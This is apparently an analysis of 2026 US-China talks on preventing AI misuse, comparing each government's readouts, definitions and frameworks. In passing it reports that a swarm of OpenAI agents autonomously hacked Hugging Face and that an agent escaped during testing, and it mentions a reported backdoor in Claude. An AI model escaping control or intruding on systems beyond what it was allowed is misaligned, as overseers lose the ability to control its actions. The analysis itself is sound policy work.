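# Whether China and the United States can agree on principles against AI misuse

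## The talks between Washington and Beijing so far

China and the United States build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and in 2026 they began a new round of official talks on the risks. Both governments say they want to prevent the misuse of AI, meaning its deliberate use by a person, group or state to cause serious harm. They can probably agree on principles against a short list of acts that both already treat as crimes or threats, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, but probably not on what an AI system may say. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking and to set up a line for warnings about serious incidents, but they had not agreed on a shared rule.

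Much of the argument is about who can obtain frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers and sell access. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. Safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, are harder to maintain on open-weight models. A company can monitor customers on its own servers and cut them off, but it cannot recall a model that someone has already downloaded, and that person can retrain it to stop refusing. When officials discuss this risk, they usually mean misuse by non-state actors, which are people or groups not acting for a government, such as criminal gangs or terrorist cells.

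Official dialogue, or Track 1, means talks between governments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, former officials and institutes, who can propose ideas but cannot make binding commitments. After an official meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own account of the meeting, which may differ from the other side's. Nearly everything the public knows about the 2026 talks comes from these readouts and from interviews, so a claim made by both governments deserves more trust than a claim made by only one.

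### From Bletchley to the pause

China and the United States both signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, warned that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or accidental. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. Later that month, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI directly.

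American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The two sides' accounts of the talks had little in common. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither government announced a second round.

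In November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this specific rule about AI in their public readouts, and Chinese scholars treat it as settled. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. That may overstate the talks' influence, since they took place six months earlier and neither military obviously wanted to hand such a decision to a machine. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy proposed building on the agreement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out more detailed controls. Sun thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

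But the nuclear statement is a poor model for an agreement on misuse, because it limits what each government does with its own weapons. A rule against misuse would also have to cover private individuals and the companies whose models they use.

After Geneva, direct official engagement on AI safety was frozen for two years, according to aisafetychina. Unofficial contacts and public appeals continued. Early in 2026, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, called at the Munich Security Conference for cooperation on catastrophic risks, and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the government talks to resume.

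### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze, but the summit's main documents do not mention AI. Two are from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs: *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the readout of the main session on 14 May, and *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), on the leaders' conversation the next day at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound. The third, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, includes details such as 200 Boeing aircraft and the export listings of more than 400 American beef plants.

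Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three "most important achievements" of the summit, along with those on trade and investment. According to aisafetychina, he also said that the purpose of the AI talks was to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Much of the American account of the visit came from officials' remarks like these. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing Making Sense of the Trump Xi Summit*, a speaker said on the second day that there was no real readout to work from, only interviews with Bessent and other officials and Trump's own comments.

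Beijing confirmed the outline on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question at the daily briefing that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the governments. His answer, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), was general on development and governance and included no agenda.

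The two sides' accounts of what happened in Beijing agree only that there is a dialogue. The clearest official statement that the talks were supposed to address misuse is Bessent's remark about non-state actors, which came from the American side.

There is indirect evidence that people in Beijing shared the concern. Just before the summit, Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, wrote that the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors was among the most pressing risks. Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended focusing on narrow areas where interests overlap. Sun named terrorist misuse, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed a bounded list that included cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and payment systems. Cai added the conditions that China would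 not accept rules defined by Washington alone and that security should not become a pretext for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. As aisafetychina points out, none of this is government policy, and scholars who publish around a summit have reason to sound constructive. Still, their statements make Bessent's account of the purpose more believable than an American claim alone would.

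Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest, but the timetable slipped. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the leaders discussed the dialogue in May without formalising it. On 20 September, some eighteen weeks after the Beijing meeting, Bessent first told reporters that it had been established.

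### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent said this in New York after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy. They discussed AI at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase during a weekend spent mostly on trade. Responsibility for the AI talks had passed from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to the team that negotiates tariffs.

The American account had one concrete item, a US proposal for a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as reported in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story. Bessent also said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese account was one sentence at the end of a Xinhua trade story, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which said the delegations "also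 held dialogues on AI-related issues." The next day, Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the talks.

Specialists were positive but cautious about the meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that it was a success because both sides had committed to continue, and that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, however, said that a warning system does not require both sides to establish trust first, only to admit that they share vulnerabilities. If Sun is right, the incident channel (the direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents) was the easiest item to agree on, and its quick acceptance is little evidence that the two governments can agree on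 harder subjects.

It was accepted within the week, or at least both governments announced it.

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The main talks, on the morning of the 24th, produced the most direct sentence about misuse on the public record. According to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He added that AI must stay under human control.

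The Chinese readout and Trump's own post give different impressions of his position. According to the readout, Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares this with what Trump had posted on Truth Social a few hours earlier. He wrote that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. He added that America's guardrail was the Justice Department. The two statements can both be true, since someone can favour talks and oppose new rules, but the readout alone would lead a reader to expect more from the American side than the post would. By Friday morning the White House had not published its own readout.

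On Friday, 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and on Saturday Beijing issued its own release, with eight points of consensus. According to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the leaders agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House version, which describes the dialogue and its purpose in almost the same words, schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", and includes the same channel. Neither side explained what would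 count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) also pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The phrase "next round" suggests that both governments count the New York conversation as the first round of the new dialogue. If so, that round was part of a weekend of trade talks, and its known result is the proposal for the channel.

In September, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to the Chinese release. This item is separate from the eight points and does not mention AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, welcomed dialogue in a post but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press report, the summit brought no major breakthroughs,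 though analysts saw value in the working-level contacts.

### November: a speech, a summit and two interviews

On 10 November Bessent returned to the subject before the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American body that promotes contact between the two countries. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the administration had begun "by establishing a new dialogue with China on SI", the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The dialogue was meant to protect both countries from the technology's risks, prevent misunderstandings, and let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident.

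EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions in the next round. China's public summary lists neither. The American agenda had changed a good deal since May, when Bessent described the talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Pre-release checks could still serve that purpose if they looked for dangerous capabilities, but Bessent did not specify this in his remarks.

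Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump then described their discussion of AI on NBC, but the accounts of his remarks are second-hand. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two leaders "think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and its article converts dollar sums into yen, so the quotations may have been translated into Japanese and back into English. Even if they are accurate, they are weaker than the headline, because Trump said only that both leaders think guardrails are good, not that they agreed to establish any.

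*Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026), a News Made Clear article relaying a Reuters report, describes a second interview in which Trump made a similar claim. It reports that he told Fox News both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. The White House promoted the interview in a release, *ICYMI* (2026), whose title lists "Super Intelligence" among the topics. So Trump very likely did claim a shared interest in some kind of rule, but he did not name one. On the same trip, he told APEC leaders that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

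Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, covers AI only briefly. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump's reported remarks deal with the bilateral relationship and Taiwan, and neither man is reported to have mentioned guardrails.

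Bessent made the largest claim about Shenzhen a day later, on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit to military AI. He ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him stating two different rules. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first would cover a missile-defence system that fires by itself at an incoming rocket, or a drone that picks its own target. The second might allow both and forbid only launching a large operation without a human order. Later in the interview Bessent settled on the narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

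Neither of two Chinese accounts of the meeting confirms the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described. Xinhua's contains nothing about military decisions, and the Chinese embassy's, as summarised by News Made Clear, uses general language about security risks and human control and sets out no specific new rules. Xi's sentence about human control could be read as covering military decisions, but he had used nearly the same sentence in September, when nobody reported a military agreement, so its reappearance in November is weak evidence for one. When Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear decisions in 2024, both governments published the sentence within a day. Beijing could have done the same after Shenzhen, but Xinhua's account includes no such sentence. Most likely, the leaders discussed the point and found no disagreement, which Bessent described as an agreement and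 the Chinese side saw no need to record. Alternatively, Beijing may be holding the wording back for a later document.

It is less clear whether the November round took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it. The presidents met on 19 November, and the AI passage in Xinhua's account mentions closer communication in the future but not a session of the dialogue. In an interview about the trip on 20 November, Bessent credited the military understanding to Trump and Xi themselves, and in Reuters' report of the interview he does not describe a meeting of the two delegations. These accounts do not establish whether officials met alongside the summit or in the last ten days of November, and they report no result from such a meeting.

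### What both governments reported and what only one did

The table sorts the 2026 claims by who made them. A claim that appears in only one column may still be true, since readouts are short and each government leaves out what does not suit it.

| Claim | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent in May; White House in September | Foreign ministry in May; release in September |
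| They will set up an incident channel | Proposal on 20 September, agreement on 25 September | Agreement in the release of 26 September |
| The next round falls in November | "By November 2026" | In November |
| The talks aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent in May | Absent from the spokesperson's answer of 19 May |
| The two sides should jointly prevent misuse | Absent from the White House sentence on the dialogue's purpose | Xi on 24 September |
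| Both leaders will call the technology "super intelligence" | White House in September | Chinese texts keep "artificial intelligence" |
| "Minimum guardrails" are a good idea | Trump on 19 November | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| AI should not act alone in major military operations | Bessent on 20 November | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |

The first three rows are solid. The sentence on the dialogue's purpose is so similar in the two September texts that negotiators almost certainly settled it together. It commits both sides only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, which is about as little as a dialogue can promise.

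The row on "super intelligence" offers a rare check on an American claim about what Xi accepted. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Beijing's release a day later used "artificial intelligence", as did Xinhua's account of Shenzhen eight weeks later. Xi may have agreed only that the Americans could use whatever term they liked. Either way, the agreement Washington announced did not change Beijing's wording, and readers should be similarly cautious about Bessent's account of the military understanding.

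Each government has separately said that it aims to prevent misuse. Bessent said so in May, with non-state actors in mind, and Xi in September, without saying whose misuse he meant. Neither statement appears in the sentence that both sides published. By November, officials on both sides were talking mostly about human control, which concerns systems that act without, or against, the people in charge of them. Misuse is a different problem, because a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is in control of what he is doing. Events may explain some of the shift. Lim and Kok report that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an incident makes a warning line look more urgent than a list of forbidden uses.

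The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

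## What each government counts as misuse of AI

When Xi proposed in September 2026 that China and the United States jointly prevent the misuse of AI, he did not specify which uses or users he meant. The two governments' publications on AI risks give part of the answer. Both governments worry that terrorists will use AI to obtain weapons and that criminals will use it to break into computer networks. They differ over political speech, and neither counts much of its own military and police use of AI as misuse.

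### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse of AI requires intent to cause serious harm. If nobody intends the harm, it is an accident, as when a hospital's scheduling software fails and patients miss operations. If the system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, specialists call it loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably a loss of control, since by public accounts nobody told OpenAI's agents to break in. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that an agent reportedly escaped during testing and that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. If a criminal had directed the same attack, it would have been misuse, and Hugging Face might not have been able to tell the difference.

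The Bletchley Declaration also distinguished "potential intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control", in a passage reprinted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

Chinese domestic documents categorize misuse less neatly. The most important one for this purpose comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers, and the committee issued a fuller Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 places the case of a terrorist who learns from a model how to make a weapon under "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

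A Chinese glossary of AI terms includes a form of misuse in its definition of loss of control, while its American counterpart does not. Both come from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since 2019. Each team wrote its own glossary so that the other could see what it meant. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the entry on loss of control, by the military law specialist Li Qiang, covers AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power, agents that drift from their instructions, and extremists who obtain weapons knowledge. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), by American experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua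 participant, told the state newspaper China Daily that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently".

The difference could cause confusion in the incident channel. A Chinese official might report a terrorist's use of a model as a loss of control, and an American reader might look for a runaway system. The difference probably matters less for Xi's repeated line about human control, because in September he mentioned misuse and human control separately, which suggests he did not think one covered the other.

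China's 2023 initiative on AI governance uses two terms for misuse, *eyong* (malicious use) and *lanyong* (improper or excessive use, as in abuse of office or overuse of antibiotics). *Lanyong* does not require malice. In a chapter of *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, Li describes how regulators apply the term within China. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ran an enforcement campaign against the *lanyong* of AI. Companies responded by tightening their checks on apps, removing tutorials for products that broke the rules, labelling generated content and improving their models' handling of medical and financial questions. Much of this has little to do with deliberate, serious harm. When Xi promises in the English readout to prevent "misuse and abuse", the Chinese side may therefore mean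 a much wider range of conduct than the American side does.

### Who the misuser is

China and the United States can most easily agree on misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for joint action against misuse by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". The chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 repeated nearly the same list, and Bessent's remark in May about non-state actors suggested a similar concern.

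But specialists in the two countries do not always mean the same thing by "non-state actor". In *AI risks from non-state actors*, an exchange of essays between American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Chan uses the term for individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. Li uses it in its broadest sense, which includes companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and loose alliances of hackers. He also writes that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly, which can't be true of every university, so he probably had a narrower group in mind there. His list of the harms they might do to national security begins with attempts to split the country, and also includes terrorist attacks and interference in elections. On Li's definitions, an overseas charity that used AI to translate leaflets for Tibetan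 independence could be a non-state actor misusing AI, whereas most Americans would call that speech. If the two governments promised to stop misuse by non-state actors without defining those terms, they would be promising different things.

Companies are harder to place, because each government suspects the other country's companies. Xiao describes two disputes from 2026. The first arose when Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model, and people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, meaning trained their own models on the American models' outputs. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Ministry of Commerce complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism". In the second, China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Neither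 dispute is about misuse as defined here, because copying a model does not in itself endanger the public, and a backdoor is only a weakness until someone exploits it. But officials discuss both as security problems, so a loose definition of misuse would bring both disputes into the talks.

Each government also sees the other as a possible misuser of AI, as the Americans made clear at Geneva. The Chinese foreign ministry's initiative opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' internal affairs or jeopardise their sovereignty, a charge that states make against other states. It also objects to "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual phrase for sanctions and export controls.

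Some groups are neither clearly state nor clearly private. Li notes reports that many non-state groups joined in cyber operations on both sides of the war in Ukraine. International lawyers have two tests for whether a state is responsible for such a group, which Li describes in the glossary as a possible model for defining control over an AI system. Under "overall control", the state is responsible if it supports an armed group and helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Under "effective control", it is responsible only if there is proof that it gave direct orders for the acts in question. If a ministry pays a hacking gang and helps plan its campaigns, but never orders a particular attack on a hospital, then by analogy the attack would be the state's under the first test and private misuse under the second. Chan adds that a group can disguise an attack so that it seems to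 come from another country, which is one of his reasons for wanting a hotline.

The Chinese initiative asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in their own military use of AI, but it does not call any military use misuse. It opposes "illegal collection and use of personal information", which excludes whatever the law allows the police to collect. American experts also treat military use separately from misuse. The Brookings glossary has an entry on military crises, which includes a government's deliberate use of an AI weapon if that use makes escalation hard to judge.

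Critics of Beijing do not accept this exemption. Alex Colville argues in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that an authoritarian government's use of AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk. The definition of misuse used here includes states, so it covers such use if one accepts that the harm is serious enough. But governments rarely sign agreements that describe their own police as the danger, so any agreement between Washington and Beijing on misuse will mostly concern private actors, and perhaps a few acts that the two states might commit against each other.

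### One word for safety and security

In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from a system's own failures, while AI security means protection against attackers or threats to a state. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan* (安全). Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and when Xiao mentions this in the Tsinghua collection, the old and new names are identical in Chinese, so she has to add the new name in English to show the change. She calls the broader trend *anquanhua*, roughly "securitisation", and complains that it has weakened international cooperation by turning a shared technical problem into a matter of national rivalry.

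*Anquan* also covers political security, meaning the security of Communist Party rule. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville replies that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to a March 2025 CAC standard on *anquan*. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

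Colville shows that the word includes political control, but there is decent evidence that Chinese concern about weapons is also sincere. Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Framework 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese officials rather than for foreigners. The CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after, and TC260 had begun turning the first version into technical standards within four months. A government that only wanted to look responsible abroad would have little reason to do this. But Sheehan and Singer also point out that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, while Framework 2.0 is guidance.

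China's priorities may be changing. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, finds that Chinese officials' concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do as agents have spread. Concordia also finds that Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The paper count is better evidence of what researchers are working on than of what regulators will enforce.

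China and the United States could sign the same sentence but understand it to impose different obligations. If they promised to cooperate against AI "safety risks", the Chinese version would say *anquan*, which also means "security". Beijing could then cite the promise when it asked an American company to stop a chatbot from discussing Taiwan's independence, and the Americans would correctly reply that they had never agreed to that. The joint sentence of September 2026 avoids this problem, whether by design or not, because it mentions only "AI-related risks and benefits". Negotiators who want a firmer commitment would do better to name the acts they want to prevent.

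### What the official texts name

TC260 lists cases of misuse among other AI risks rather than in a category of their own. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports that the committee sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from applying it, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. The committee grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. Its most specific passage on misuse is about weapons. It warns that extremists or terrorists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" them, in a translation quoted by China Daily, and advises developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training.

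Framework 2.0 also has the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warns that such models make it easier for criminals to train their own "malicious models". It proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this remedy unsatisfying, and it does little to stop criminals who remove the safeguards on purpose.

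China has no single AI law. Li lists about a dozen laws and regulations that apply to misuse by non-state actors, including the Biosecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Law, which legislators amended in 2025 to cover AI. In July 2026, Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should "prevent abuses and malicious use" and set up early-warning and emergency-response systems.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is the main public text on the American side. It identifies cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as the main national security risks from the most capable models. It assigns testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The plan also has CAISI examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, so American officials, too, list political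 content alongside weapons. They treat it as a defect in a foreign product, while Chinese regulators can hold a company in China responsible for it.

In June 2026 the Trump administration added an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. According to Xiao's summary, they emphasise cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and the malicious use of advanced AI. Some American states have gone further on reporting. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva security institute GCSP, notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model's parameters and loss of control, and that New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours. Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

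The table shows which uses of AI each government names as harms. The Chinese column draws on the 2023 initiative and the two TC260 frameworks, and the American column draws on the 2025 plan and the June 2026 orders.

| Use of AI | Chinese texts | American texts |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, in Framework 2.0 | Yes, in the Action Plan |
| Cyberattack | Yes, in Framework 1.0 | Yes, in the Action Plan |
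| Fraud | Indirectly: the initiative names organised crime groups as misusers | In part: the Action Plan covers deepfakes offered as evidence in court |
| Disinformation | Yes, in the initiative | No: the Action Plan has references to misinformation taken out of federal risk guidance |
| Political subversion | Yes, as interference in a country's internal affairs and social order | Only as foreign influence through an adversary's AI systems |
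| Surveillance | Only as illegal collection of personal data | Only as a complaint about Chinese companies' influence on surveillance standards |

The entry for cyberattacks in the Chinese column relies on a consultancy's outline, Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists cyberattack misuse among the risks in version 1.0 of TC260's framework. It also lists "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to influence what a population believes, so TC260 grouped hacking with propaganda.

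Weapons and cyberattacks are the only uses that both sides clearly name. The gap on fraud probably matters little, since fraud is a crime in both countries with or without AI, and neither government has a reason to defend it. The gap on disinformation matters more because the American position has reversed. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions disinformation, in 2023, and less than two years later a new administration was removing the subject from official guidance. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder how long any American list of misuses would last.

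None of these texts prohibits any use of AI. A government can name a harm in a framework or plan without creating a duty, and most of the acts in the upper rows are already illegal under older laws. The lists are useful as evidence of what each government would be willing to discuss.

### What Chinese specialists would put on the list

The proposals that Chinese scholars published around the May 2026 summit are similar to the upper rows of the table. According to aisafetychina's summaries, Cai Cuihong's list of high-risk issues also includes AI systems that escape control and limits on AI in nuclear command. Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to agree on "red lines", and grouped terrorist misuse with deepfakes and runaway agents as cross-border risks. Xiao asked for talks on terminology and for joint or parallel exercises, and was worried about a malfunction that looks like an attack.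 Officials would most need to distinguish accident from misuse in such a case, and might have only hours to do so.

In September Xiao went further and proposed organising the official dialogue by type of risk. She took her three types from the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, and listed them as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report's term for the first is "malicious use", which can include use by states. Xiao's narrower wording makes the subject easier for the two governments to discuss, but it leaves out hacking by their own agencies.

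Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She suggests starting with cyber and biological risks, agreeing on protected categories of infrastructure, and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. These lists would be use prohibitions, which forbid a harmful act whatever opinions are involved. But she puts coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation in the same category. That would bring in content control, meaning rules on what an AI system may say, justified by political, moral or cultural values. The two governments could probably agree that nobody should use AI to shut down a hospital, but they would have to argue about nearly every example of disinformation.

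Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua who replied to Chan, argues that misuse by non-state actors is a good subject for cooperation because it is mainly technical rather than ideological. That is true of pathogens and malware, but Zheng's list of shared threats also includes "information manipulation". Qi Haotian of Peking University argues more carefully that cooperation should focus on specific high-risk uses, such as network intrusion and biological misuse, so that the two countries need not agree about political values first.

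Chan, an American, narrows the scope of misuse in the same way in his essay. He describes seven ways in which non-state actors could misuse AI, including deepfakes, phishing and small autonomous weapons, but the common limits he proposes on what models will produce cover only three areas: cyber, chemical and biological. They leave out disinformation, which he lists as a danger, and an agreement would have to draw roughly the same line. Even an agreement that narrow may be hard to reach. Lia Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, quotes Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University, who said that agreeing on where and how AI can be used would be "a tall order", particularly on security.

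### What developers forbid

Leading developers in both countries have written their own rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could become dangerous without further safeguards. Its misuse thresholds include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and with cyberattacks. Another set covers models that might deceive the people overseeing them, so the company distinguishes misuse from loss of control.

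The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a similar framework in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, and it covers misuse including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The resemblance is encouraging but is weak evidence that the two countries reached the same view independently, because Concordia works closely with foreign safety researchers and knows the Western frameworks well.

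Chinese companies' public commitments mostly concern procedures. Li reports that eighteen firms disclosed 43 practices in July 2025 under an industry pledge, covering areas such as risk management, data security and testing by simulated attack. American companies' terms of use tend to list more forbidden acts. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for example, covers weapons, attacks on infrastructure and fraud, and restricts surveillance and censorship. A restriction on surveillance can apply to a government that buys the product, and neither Washington nor Beijing has included a similar restriction in the texts compared above.

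The main open-source models also come with lists of prohibited uses, though these are harder to enforce. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun wants each government to make its own open-source companies remain responsible for their models after release, but he does not explain how a company could supervise a copy on someone else's computer.

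## Help with making biological and chemical weapons

Both governments name biological and chemical weapons as a danger of AI, and leading developers in both countries have rules against helping people make them. Under a shared ban, each government would promise that its companies' AI systems will not help anyone make such a weapon. Neither government mentioned such a ban in its account of the 2026 talks. But the heads of three AI companies have asked for one to be written into law, and a Chinese arms control association has endorsed part of the idea.

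### How much AI helps

Uplift is the ability to do harm that a person gains from AI beyond what they could get from other sources. A model that repeats a library textbook gives almost none, however alarming its answer looks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but the biological weapons it tried to make killed nobody. The worry is that AI could supply the skill that a group like Aum lacked.

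Researchers measure uplift in two main ways. The cheaper way is to have experts grade a model's answers to hard questions. The better way is to give two groups the same task, one with AI and the other with only the internet, and compare their results.

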